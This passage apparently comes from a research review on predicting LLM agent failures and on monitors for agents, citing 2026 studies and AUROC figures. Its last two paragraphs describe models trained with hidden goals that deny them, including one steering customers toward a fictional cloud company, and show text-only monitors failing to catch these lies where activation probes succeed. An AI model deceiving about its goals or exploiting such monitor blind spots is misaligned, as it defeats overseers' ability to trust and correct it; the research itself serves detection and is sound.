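When the team replaced the Qwen agent's planning model with the stronger Claude Opus 5, the monitor's AUROC fell to 0.72 and its false alarm rate tripled. They used the new planner to rerun tasks the original agent had failed, so harder tasks may explain part of the change. In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) also found serious calibration errors on some new agents in a software-repair benchmark, but couldn't establish the same pattern on a second benchmark.

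*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) warns that task difficulty can also inflate these results. In the CURA tests, information from before the agent's first action was enough for an AUROC of 0.69, so part of the final 0.83 probably reflects the task rather than how the attempt went.

Some predictors do work on new agents. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) describes Precog-RM, which learns a general representation of agents' attempts and then predicts outcomes from a few labelled examples. Precog-RM worked on tasks and models that were not in its training data, but as with robots, someone has to supply the labelled examples.

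### Where the comparison with robots breaks down

A robot monitor can check what happens after the robot acts against what physics predicts, and physics is the same for every policy, but nothing comparable determines what should follow a sentence in a conversation.

Computer agents are an intermediate case, because a command to delete a file has the same effect whichever model issues it. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) used customer-service runs from four language models to map which kinds of action follow which. The single map could reproduce the runs of all four models, which they take as evidence that the tools and tasks shape an agent's sequence of actions more than the model does. This is a weak test, because they built the map from all four models' runs, and the models could still follow the same sequences with very different frequencies.

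CURA makes little use of this regularity. It predicts the next screen without using the agent's action, so it learns how screens usually change when that agent succeeds. Including the actions helped the surgical-robot monitor and might help a monitor for computer-use agents transfer better.

The other difference is in the labels, because a camera can usually show whether a cup ended up in the bowl, but a complete transcript may not show whether a statement was a lie. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues tested this with models that had been trained to have different hidden goals. Two of these models could deny having a particular goal in the same words when only one of them was lying. With the models' written reasoning removed, a monitor limited to the text could not tell the two cases apart, but a probe on the activations did so with an AUROC of 0.995.

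Sometimes the researchers can't be sure of the right label. They trained one model to steer business customers toward a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so. The probe recognized the false denials almost perfectly with business customers, but it flagged only 2% of the same denials with users on the free plan, where the model had learned to behave normally. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in this setting. It is impossible to tell from the transcripts whether that is true, and so whether the probe was right not to flag the denials or missed nearly every lie.
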